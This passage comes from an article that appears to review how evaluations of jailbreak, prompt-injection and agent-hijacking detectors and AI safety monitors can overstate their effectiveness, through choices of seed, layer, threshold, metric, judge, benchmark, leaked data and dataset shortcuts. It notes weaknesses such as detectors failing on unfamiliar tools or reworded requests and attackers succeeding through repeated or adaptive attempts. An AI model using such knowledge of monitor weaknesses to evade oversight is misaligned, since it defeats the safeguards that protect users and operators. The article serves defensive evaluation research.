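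Because the seed controls several things at once, Tehabsim and colleagues also fixed the test prompts and the anomaly detector's randomness, and redrew only the reference bank. Recall for SAA on Mistral still ranged from 0 to 100%. They then replaced 200 of the bank's malicious entries with prompts resembling SAA attacks, none of which were in the test. On Llama-3, average recall for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall from 43.8% to 32.4% for SAA and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the others.

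Stray entries in the bank can also affect the result. Three entries in the released Llama-2 bank are leftover formatting from the source dataset, and they happen to lie near SAA prompts. Across 50 randomly drawn banks, those containing more of these entries tended to have a higher AUROC for SAA (rank correlation 0.83).

Zhang and colleagues tried several banks on Llama-2. Averaged over three attacks, AUROC was 0.838 with 200 entries of each kind, 0.938 with 800, 0.912 with 1,200 and 0.906 with 1,600. The default, 800, scored highest. With other combinations of source datasets, the mean was 0.880. The scores for the default bank match those in the main results, so the comparison used the same test. The article doesn't show that the team chose the default from this comparison. But a team that chose its default this way would overstate its score, for the same reason as a team that reports the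 best of several detectors.

The choice of seed can also change a detector's false-positive rate substantially while changing its AUROC only modestly. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a detector for harmful responses, gives results for seeds 42, 43 and 44. On one dataset, AUROC was 0.984 with a standard deviation of 0.001, but the false-positive rate was 6.1% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The main results use seed 42 and the appendix covers all three, so readers can see some of the variation between seeds. The three runs share one component that was trained only once, so the results don't show how much retraining it would change them.

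### The network layer

A probe usually reads one layer of a language model, and large models have dozens. A team that tests a probe at every layer and reports the best result is in effect choosing among dozens of detectors. The advantage this gives depends on how much the results differ between layers.

Choosing the best layer made little difference in one study. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to recognize deception in four versions of Google's Gemma 3, which have between 26 and 62 layers, and reported the best layer for each. AUROC was above 0.996 at every layer beyond the first 30% of the network, so choosing the best layer could add less than 0.004 over any other layer in that range.

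The choice of layer mattered much more in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a comparison of ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B. For two of the probes, the usual validation procedure chose layers 4 and 5, where they separated lies from honest answers poorly. The main results instead use layers 22 and 36, chosen with role-play data. This departure from the usual procedure was disclosed, and an appendix gives the early layers as controls. Moving one probe from layer 4 to layer 22 raised one of its scores from 0.645 to 0.862 but lowered another from 0.520 to 0.170. Both probe designs came from earlier research, so giving them better layers would not have made the new probe look better in the comparison.

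Choosing the layer on training data avoids the problem because the test sets don't influence the choice. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all 32 layers of a model by cross-validation within the training set and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues did much the same for their linear probe.

Researchers can also reuse a choice of layers from an earlier study. When Zhang and colleagues ran HiddenDetect for comparison, they used layers 16 to 29 because earlier work had reported the best performance there. Tehabsim and colleagues then used the same range.

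### The threshold

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) built a detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks from three small neural networks. Each network estimates the probability that a prompt is an attack, and GuardNet flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold. They tested it on 50 prompts that a language model had written for them and on 200 public prompts that they call a blind test.

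| Test set | Threshold | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts | 0.50, the usual default | 0.77 |
| 50 prompts | 0.65, the best on these prompts | 0.92 |
| 200 prompts | 0.80, the best on these prompts | 0.71 |

Moving the threshold raised F1 by 0.15 without any change to the networks. Part of that gain may be real, since averaging three networks can easily produce scores for which 0.50 is a bad cutoff. But the threshold that is best on these 50 prompts also fits their chance features, and measuring how much of the gain carries over would require different prompts.

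Neves and colleagues compared both thresholds and versions of GuardNet on the same 50 prompts. They list at least 15 versions, eight of which have an F1 score on that set, ranging from 0.72 to 0.92. Each score is the version's maximum over many thresholds, so 0.92 is the highest result across all eight versions and the thresholds tried for each.

The blind result is not fully blind either, because 0.71 is also a maximum over thresholds, this time on the 200 test prompts. At that threshold, GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones. These rates and the F1 imply that half the prompts were harmful. A detector that flagged every prompt would then have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of

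2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

So GuardNet at its best threshold was only 0.05 better than no detection at all, by a metric that doesn't penalize this heavily.

The comparison with other detectors ranks them by maximum F1 over thresholds. By the same arithmetic, any detector that gives scores can reach 0.67 if its threshold is low enough to flag everything. Yet two of the competitors have maximum F1 scores of 0.14 and 0.00, so their thresholds can't have gone that low, and they did not get the full benefit that GuardNet got from tuning. AUROC doesn't have this problem, and by that measure GuardNet still beat both, with 0.75 against 0.57 and 0.60.

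This is a case of actual selection, and Neves and colleagues disclose most of it. They mention the calibrated threshold and possible leakage alongside the score of 0.92 in the abstract, and they warn in the article that tuning a threshold on the final test set gives overly optimistic results. It would have been stricter to keep the threshold at 0.65 for the 200 prompts and report the resulting F1.

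#### Harmless prompts that set the threshold

Even a team that never tunes its threshold on attacks must choose the harmless prompts used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues first used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of ordinary instructions, and aimed for a false-positive rate of 5%. When they applied the resulting thresholds to real user prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Other detectors also exceeded the target. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model had false-positive rates above 5%. The 20 combinations include those with a simple text-based detector that the team added for comparison.

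Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false alarms down, but recall fell with them. These are the results for MTK on Llama-2:

| Prompts used to set the threshold | False-positive rate on ToxicChat | Mean recall over 12 attack families |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| ToxicChat | 5.4% | 57.0% |

A team could report either recall as the result "at a 5% false-positive rate", since the first threshold does give about 5% on Dolly. The experiment shows how much this choice can change the reported recall, but it doesn't show that anyone chose Dolly to get a better result. Zhang and colleagues used Dolly in some tests, but their main results use harmless prompts from ToxicChat.

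A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the detection rate for one attack family. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

#### Strict and loose modes

The guardrail Qwen3Guard labels some content "controversial". Its strict mode counts this content as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calculates the average score using whichever mode did better on each benchmark. It discloses this in a note under the results and underlines the chosen scores.

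Other results show how much choosing the better mode for each test can raise the reported scores. On a multilingual test in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 86.8 in loose mode and 79.6 in strict mode. Harsh and colleagues tested the same version on English prompts and found the opposite order, with an F1 of 61.3 in loose mode and 75.6 in strict mode. An operator who has to choose one mode without knowing which kind of prompt will arrive loses about 7 points on the first test or 14 on the second, but an average of the best mode on each test leaves out both losses.

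### The metric

In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK looked better when measured by AUROC than by recall, especially recall at a strict false-positive rate. The table gives averages over twelve attack families, with thresholds set on real prompts.

| Language model | AUROC | Recall at a 5% target | Recall at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
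| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |

MTK had its lowest AUROC on Vicuna, but also its highest recall at the 1% target. The choice of metric can also change which detector looks better, so a study could favour either one while reporting only accurate numbers. On Llama-3, MTK beat the linear probe on AUROC (0.962 to 0.938) and on recall at the 5% target (74.2% to 68.3%). At the 1% target, however, the probe caught 41.6% of attacks and MTK only 17.4%. The probe's result was the highest mean recall at 1% for any of the four detectors on any of the language models.

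In a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Harsh and colleagues compared 14 guardrails on 79,331 samples. They ranked the guardrails by recall because they considered missed harm worse than a false alarm. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard came first, with 84.0% recall. Nvidia's Nemotron guard had the highest F1, accuracy and AUROC, and Google's ShieldGemma had the highest precision.

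A detector that flags everything would come first in a ranking by recall. The Qwen guard flagged about 46% of the safe samples, compared with 31% for Nemotron and 12% for ShieldGemma. F1 only partly corrects for overflagging on this test. Because 54.7% of the samples are unsafe, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 guardrails scored.

The Qwen guard's first place by recall also depends on its mode. Harsh and colleagues report that loose mode would lower its recall to 46.8% and its rank to tenth. They published all the metrics and the results for both modes, so readers can redo the ranking. Their results show that the winner depends on the metric, but nothing in the paper suggests that they chose recall to make Qwen win.

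Researchers who combine several metrics into one score still have to choose which metrics to include and how much each counts. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, averaged five measures with equal weight: two for performance against attacks, and one each for false positives, added delay and memory use. Prompt-Guard had the highest combined score, although the survey notes possible gaps in that guardrail's detection of attacks. Under this formula, a guardrail can make up for weak detection by being small and fast.

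Averaging over attack settings can also make a detector look better. Zhang and colleagues tested MTK in 27 settings against attacks designed to evade it, and report an average recall of 85%. In six of those settings, the attack never got the language model to comply, and MTK caught every attempt. Without those six, the average is 81%. In the setting they chose for comparing MTK with other detectors, its recall was 76%. All three recall figures are in the article, but a reader who sees only the overall average gets the most favourable one.

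### The judge

Some studies test a guardrail by attacking a language model and counting how often it gives a harmful answer. Another language model, called the judge, usually decides which answers are harmful. If the judge misses harmful answers, a guardrail that lets them through will look effective.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge can change the result. Two language models each answered 900 harmful requests disguised in various ways. Eight judges, given the same instructions, then each labelled every answer as a refusal, an evasive answer, compliance or gibberish. The table shows the share that each judge labelled as compliance.

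| Judge | Answers from Qwen2.5-7B | Answers from Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

The three judges with the highest rates mostly labelled compliant answers as evasive. Without them, the highest rate was 2.0 times the lowest for the first model and 2.7 times for the second. That gap is still large enough to change a conclusion about a guardrail.

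An overall agreement rate would not have revealed the problem. Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of 900 answers from Gemma as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of them. Most of the answers were refusals, so a judge that labelled everything a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%. Bin Safi therefore recommends publishing how often a judge used each label, which would expose a judge that never used "compliance".

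No judge's labels can be treated as the correct answers, and the reference judge may be too lenient. Using human volunteers' labels for samples of the answers, Bin Safi's weighted estimates of compliance were 27.1% and 28.2%, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% using the reference judge's labels for the same items. The human samples were small, and the volunteers worked with slightly different categories. The low scores come from general-purpose judges that had to reply with a single word, so they may not apply to models trained for judging.

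Automatic judges can also overcount harmful answers. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that one such judge had counted as harmful and found that only 3 contained harmful content someone could act on.

After choosing a judge, a team can still affect its results through the labelling instructions. Bin Safi revised some of Claude Opus 5's labels after the first round, for example by ruling that advice on preventing a crime counts as evasive when the user asked how to commit it. Together, the revisions raised the share of answers that weren't refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, but raised the compliance rate only from 21.8% to 22.0%. A team could therefore report a large change or almost none, depending on which rate it used.

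*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the answers of six language models fixed and gave the judge 12 differently worded prompts. The resulting safety rankings were similar. Their average Kendall's tau was 0.89, so two rankings disagreed on average on fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their places, and the changes were mainly in the middle. But in the copyright category, the measured rate of harmful answers varied by 39.6 points.

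Neither study found anyone choosing a judge to get a favourable result, but Bin Safi's experiment shows that someone could get one unintentionally. There are good reasons to use small judges: they are cheap, run on a single computer and give repeatable labels. In this test, however, they made attacks look far less successful than the larger judges did.

### The benchmark

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre created GuardBench, a benchmark of 40 datasets with a public leaderboard. Soon after the leaderboard opened in 2025, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B ranked first, with an average F1 of 86.4, and IBM held six of the top ten places. IBM Research's announcement, *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, stresses that the test was independent and included languages on which IBM had not trained the model.

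The workshop comparison by Harsh and colleagues gave a different order, with Granite Guardian fifth by recall (68.8%) and fourth by F1. The two results are compatible because the leaderboard had no Qwen guard, which came first by recall in the workshop paper, and Harsh and colleagues tested a newer version of Granite Guardian on different data. But a buyer who saw only one comparison would rank Granite Guardian differently depending on which one it was.

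The gaps between guardrails changed as well. On GuardBench, Granite Guardian led MD-Judge by 12 points of F1. In the workshop comparison, which used a newer version of each, it led by half a point, and MD-Judge had the higher recall.

A benchmark's average also depends on which scores its makers include. GuardBench averages six scores, five for prompts (in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish) and one for English responses. MD-Judge ranked eleventh on the average but second on English responses, 0.4 points behind first place. Its developers could accurately call it nearly the best on the leaderboard at checking English responses, while a competitor could cite its eleventh place.

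In the workshop comparison, one dataset supplied 85% of the samples, including all of the safe ones. The Qwen guard ranked first overall mainly because of its results on that dataset. On StrongREJECT, a set of 154 harmful prompts in the same comparison, it ranked eleventh of 14, with a recall of 54.5%. Granite Guardian and four others detected all 154 prompts.

| Guardrail | Recall on all unsafe samples | Recall on StrongREJECT |
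|---|---|---|
| Qwen guard | 84.0% | 54.5% |
| Nemotron | 77.3% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 100% |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 100% |

A team that tested on both could put either the Qwen guard or Granite Guardian ahead by publishing the results from only one. Harsh and colleagues published both, which avoids this selection and lets readers see that the ranking changes.

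Another benchmark, also called *TRACE* (2026) but unrelated to the detector, tested 18 guardrails on the prompts, reasoning and final answers of language models. Guardrails built on Qwen models generally detected unsafe content better than those of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. This supports using Qwen as the base for a guardrail, but the result covers guardrails from several developers, so it does not show that the particular Qwen guard in the workshop paper outperformed the others again.

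Developers don't choose the datasets or metric on an independent leaderboard, but they can still decide which leaderboards to publicize. The Joint Research Centre chose GuardBench's datasets and metric, and the paper describing GuardBench came out before IBM released Granite Guardian, so IBM's announcement doesn't show that the company picked a favourable benchmark.

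## When a detector does worse on new data, is selective reporting the cause?

Selective reporting usually explains only a small part of a detector's drop on new data. Picking the luckiest of 20 equally good detectors on 200 hostile prompts adds about 5 points to its measured recall, but some detectors in recent studies lost 50 or 90 points on new data. Drops that large need other causes, such as leaked test prompts or cues that reveal which dataset a prompt came from. Selection still matters because the detector that gains most from a leak or a misleading cue is also the most likely to win the comparison and appear in the paper.

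A published test and a later one usually differ in several ways. To find out why a detector did worse on the later test, researchers need a comparison that changes only one thing.

| Possible cause | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| A lucky pick among many candidates | Retest all the candidates on fresh prompts from the same source |
| Leaked test data | Train the same design with and without the suspected prompts |
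| Dataset shortcuts | Make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their wording as close as possible |
| A new source of prompts | Leave one whole dataset out of training, then test on it |
| A changed share of attacks | Keep both error rates fixed and recalculate precision |
| An attacker who adapts | Compare fixed attacks with attacks revised in response to the detector |

Retesting all the candidates works because luck affects the winner differently from the rest. On fresh prompts, the winner's score tends to fall, the lowest scores tend to rise, and the average stays about the same. If every candidate's score falls, the main cause is something other than selective reporting.

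### Ten guardrails on 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy dropped by 6.5 points, the smallest change among the nine guardrails for which Young tabulates both scores.

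All nine detectors did worse on the new data, so reporting only the one that scored highest by chance can't be the main explanation. With 1,300 prompts, picking the best scorer of ten equally good guardrails would inflate its measured accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points.

Some of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. The public set had about 500 harmless prompts and the new set had only 10. Most of the guardrails were better at passing harmless prompts than at catching harmful ones, so their accuracy would have fallen on the new set even if their error rates had stayed the same. The last column below shows an estimate of this effect, based on each guardrail's overall error rates.

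| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop in points | Drop expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 2.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5.0 |

LlamaGuard-3-8B passes nearly every prompt, and the mix of harmful and harmless prompts accounts for almost all of its drop. Granite Guardian's error rates also barely changed, but they were already high. Overall, it caught only half of the harmful prompts and passed only two-thirds of the harmless ones.

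Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones. It classified 49 of the new prompts correctly, and at most 10 of those were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones.

A set of 145 prompts is large enough to establish a drop of that size, since Young puts the margin of error at 8.2 points. It is too small to rank the four best guardrails, which scored between 41.5% and 51.0%. It also gives almost no information about false alarms. A guardrail that flagged every prompt would have had the highest score, 93%.

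The two sets also differ in style and subject. Many public prompts ask outright for something harmful or follow well-known jailbreak formulas, while the new ones present requests as research, business or personal emergencies. Young acknowledges that the prompts written for the study may favour styles expected to succeed. In one new prompt, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A guardrail built to flag violence or malware could reasonably let that through, so some recorded misses may come from a different definition of harm.

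Young suspects that the guardrails had been trained on public benchmarks, but says the results can't prove it. Two more test sets would help identify the cause, one with new prompts in the old style and one with public prompts rewritten in the new style. If the guardrails did well on the first set and badly on the second, style would be the likely cause. If they did badly on the first set, they had probably memorized the public prompts or fitted them too closely.

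### Leaked test prompts

Researchers can check for leaks most easily when they have the training data. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety classifier they built at the company Billennium. They searched their training data for prompts from six public benchmarks, found 899 of the 900 prompts from one, and excluded that benchmark from their results.

Finding copies of test examples in the training data does not show how much they raised the score. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) measures this effect for a related task, finding security flaws in code. Adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the share added. The paper also reports data leakage in 57% of the language-model security studies it reviewed.

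A search for exact copies can miss leaks, because two jailbreak collections may contain paraphrases of the same template. The leakage audit in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) therefore checks whether each test prompt shares any run of 13 words with the training data, and also measures how similar the prompt is in meaning to its closest match there.

A detector doesn't always do better when its training data includes the attack text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released prompt-injection detectors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables and code, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates agents using tools.

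PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the outputs of shopping tools, where PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that used the 53 instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. The comparison is rough because nine is a small number, but it gives no evidence that training on the instructions helped once the surrounding text had changed. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data.

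### Cues that identify the dataset

A detector can also score well without any leak. If all the harmless training prompts are office emails and all the hostile ones come from a jailbreak collection, the detector only has to recognize emails. Ordinary cross-validation won't expose this, because it puts prompts from every dataset into both the training and test sets.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared cross-validation with a leave-one-dataset-out test, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. After merging two datasets that were nearly alike, Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with a dataset left out, a gap of 8.4 points. The gap was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

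Selection probably doesn't explain the Llama result. Six of the datasets have official test sets, and the AUROC was 0.997 on these new prompts from familiar sources. If a lucky choice of probe had inflated the cross-validation score, the score should have fallen there too. Fomin also reported the default choice, the network's final layer (layer 31), although layer 27 had higher accuracy in the leave-one-dataset-out test (82.3% against 81.8%).

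Copied prompts don't explain the gap either. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. Such copies make a left-out dataset easier to classify, so removing them would probably widen the gap.

The way Fomin combines the results may explain some of the drop. The overall AUROC compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.5 from one may not mean the same as 0.5 from another. Within single datasets, where this problem doesn't arise, the AUROC still ranged from 0.994 to 0.655.

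There is good evidence that the activations reveal which dataset a prompt came from. A simple classifier identified the right dataset from them 89.1% of the time, and another that used features extracted from the activations reached 96.6%, compared with about 6% for guessing. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only hostile or only harmless prompts, so identifying one of these also gives the label. But leaving a dataset out of training also lowered accuracy on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, by 12.5 points on average.

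It is less clear whether these cues cause the gap. Fomin removed the 14 features that depended most on particular datasets, and the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points. Removing the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with what identifies an attack. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and none of the seven standard remedies in the study closed it.

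In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) later followed the user's message with a short instruction asking the language model to classify that message, and applied the probe there. This raised AUROC by up to about 4 points in leave-one-dataset-out tests, but they do not claim that it removes the gap.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested for shortcuts more directly. They had a language model replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. One probe, on Gemma-3-4B, classified 99.0% of the original test prompts correctly but recognized only 24.4% of the rewritten ones as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless content in a different form, the figure rose to 82.7%. Since the paraphrases kept the meaning, the probe must have relied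 heavily on the form of the request.

Similar cues exist in records of agents' tool calls. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), a detector that used only metadata, such as tool names, had an AUROC of 0.898 when the training and test sets shared tasks and 0.640 when they didn't. The AUROC of a detector that also read the content fell from 0.992 to 0.891. Only the data split changed, so the drops measure how much each detector had gained from recognizing tasks.

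### Rare attacks

Precision falls as attacks become rarer, even if a detector's error rates stay the same. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that check records of agents' actions for signs of hijacking. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some studies.

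An operator is likely to see far fewer attacks. If π is the share of sessions that contain one, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Abbasi and colleagues applied this to a detector of their own, a logistic regression that uses the tools an agent called and simple features of its behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.879. At a threshold fixed on the training data, its recall was 0.771 and its false-positive rate 0.192. If 2% of sessions contain an attack, its precision is

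0.02 × 0.771 / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.0154 / 0.2036 = 0.076

In 1,000 sessions containing 20 attacks, the detector would catch about 15 of the attacks and raise 188 false alarms. On the study's test set, where half the sessions contained attacks, the same error rates give a precision of 0.80. No one knows the true share of attacks, but even at 10% the precision would be only 0.31.

A detector's precision also depends on which harmless sessions it is tested on. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of those designed to be hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. A team could therefore triple its reported precision by reporting results on only the ordinary sessions instead of only the hard ones.

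A change in the attack rate is the easiest cause to separate from the others, because doing so requires no new data. If a study reports recall and the false-positive rate, a reader can calculate the precision for any attack rate. If precision drops by more than this calculation predicts, the rest of the drop must come from a change in recall or the false-positive rate.

### Other benchmarks and unfamiliar tools

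Six of the eleven audited evaluations had no test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five had only a partial one. Abbasi and colleagues trained five of their own detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on a second source, recorded AgentDojo sessions. The AUROCs ranged from 0.473 to 0.520, about the same as random guessing.

A result near chance could mean that the second benchmark is too hard. To check, they trained the same five designs on AgentDojo and tested them on other tasks from that benchmark. AUROCs ranged from 0.741 to 0.996. The strongest design, which reads the full text of a session, scored 0.999 within AgentDrift and 0.996 within AgentDojo, but 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. The weakest design also did poorly within AgentDojo, so its failure to transfer is harder to interpret.

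The wording of the sessions explains much of this pattern. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. AgentDrift's sessions contain different telltale text, left by the templates that generated them. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on either benchmark by learning phrases that are useless on the other. The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of a successful hijack, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

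AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that had not trained on either benchmark, did much better. It asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, in a test where the researchers had registered their predictions. Meta had already evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so that figure may be somewhat high. With the monitor's standard alert rule, its precision would be only 0.096 at a 2% attack rate.

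### Attackers who respond, and attacks that change over time

New benchmarks still contain fixed attacks, but a real attacker can adapt to a detector. Fomin notes that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

An attacker can benefit from selection just as a developer can. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 1 − 0.95^50 = 92% chance that at least one gets through, even though the detector's recall on single prompts is still 95%. Researchers can isolate the effect of adaptation by holding the detector and the attackers' goals fixed and comparing recall on fixed prompts with recall after the attackers have had a chance to adapt.

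Attacks also change when nobody is targeting a particular detector. Researchers can test for this by training a detector on early prompts and testing it on later ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports such a test for a classifier trained on one month of data, and concludes that a fixed classifier eventually becomes ineffective. A random split of the same data would have hidden the problem by putting later jailbreaks into the training set.

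### How selection makes the other causes worse

Luck usually adds a few points to a winner's score, much less than many of the drops described above, though the studies use different metrics and are not strictly comparable.

A team that picks the highest-scoring detector selects for everything that raises the score, not only luck. Suppose 20 detectors differ on a familiar benchmark for three independent reasons: real skill, reliance on a cue found only in that benchmark, and luck. If each reason contributes a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the winner will score about 9 points above the average, with about 3 points from each. Testing the winner on fresh prompts from the same benchmark removes the gain from luck, and testing it on a new benchmark also removes the gain from the cue.

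If the detectors' reliance on the cue varies three times as much, the winner's lead grows to about 17 points, of which about 14 come from the cue and fewer than 2 from luck. A larger test set would reduce the effect of luck but would not remove the 14 points that come from the cue. The standard corrections for picking a winner wouldn't remove them either, because they assume that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts.

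Real comparisons can be worse than this example, because the detectors that do best on familiar data sometimes do worst on new data. Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from three of their detectors to simulate an agent whose tools are all new.

| Detector | AUROC with familiar tools | AUROC with all tools unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of tool calls and behaviour | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 |
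| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The detectors' ranking reverses completely with unfamiliar tools. A team that reported only the top detector from the familiar-tool test would publish the one whose performance drops most when the tools change, and readers would not learn that another detector held up better. Randomly hiding some tool names during training partly avoids the reversal. It raised the sequence detector's AUROC with unfamiliar tools to 0.794 without lowering its performance with familiar ones.

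Choosing a detector by the wrong metric can have a similar effect. On the balanced AgentDrift test, AlignmentCheck's standard rule has an F1 of 0.82 and the sequence detector has 0.79, so a team that ranked by F1 would pick AlignmentCheck. But at a 2% attack rate, AlignmentCheck's precision is 0.073, compared with 0.238 for the sequence detector.

A buyer who chose the top-ranked detector on BIPIA from the fifteen in Liu's study would have picked PIGuard, which missed almost all of the AgentDojo attacks. Horizon-Labs, a detector whose training data included agent-style inputs, caught 82.2% of them. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.01, so the BIPIA ranking did not help predict the AgentDojo ranking.

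A team can try to avoid the problem by choosing its detector on unfamiliar data, but that data is then no longer a clean test. Górski and colleagues found two common changes to training that raised F1 on familiar data but lowered it on a benchmark of new prompts, so they had good reason to use the new prompts for selection. They used that benchmark to choose their underlying language model and their final classifier, after a search that included 62 trial runs. They then reported results on the same benchmark and warned that selecting on it biases the scores.

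This kind of selection can also make a drop look smaller than it is. Fomin kept the default layer for Llama, but for the other three language models chose the layer with the best accuracy in the leave-one-dataset-out test. That tends to raise the lower of the two scores in each comparison, so the gaps for those three models are probably slightly larger than the reported 8.0 to 16.5 points.

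## Do unfavourable results go unpublished?

Some unfavourable results on safety classifiers and attack detectors almost certainly stay unpublished, but there is no published estimate of how many. Selection within a study can leave evidence, such as the unusually favourable seeds in MTK's released code, but a team that abandons a weak detector usually releases nothing. The case for publication bias in this field is therefore indirect. It depends on what researchers and companies gain from good results, and on evidence from medicine and a leaderboard for chat models, where outsiders could count some of the unpublished tests.

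### Why a weak detector rarely becomes a paper

A paper that proposes a detector normally compares it with older ones, and readers expect the new one to do better. If it does worse, its developers can adjust it until it does better, look for a benchmark where it already does, or drop the project.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success. If a probe catches few attacks, the method may not work, or the team may have trained the probe on too few examples or on the wrong layer of the model. Reviewers can reasonably ask for many more experiments before they accept that a method doesn't work, and a team with a failed project has little reason to run them.

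*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Youqian Zhang, 2026) argues that even a defence that works is hard to publish. An attack paper only has to show that some system fails under some conditions, while a defence paper has to show that its method works across many models, datasets and adaptive attackers without making the system much slower or less useful. Even then, a later attack can overturn the result. A detector with middling results, even accurately reported ones, will look unfinished by that standard.

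Companies that sell or promote a detector can choose which test results to announce. IBM publicized its first place on GuardBench, but nothing would have obliged it to announce a low ranking. However, Zhang points out that companies also keep working defences private and gain little from describing them in detail, so the public record may lack good company detectors as well as bad ones.

### Attack papers have the opposite incentive

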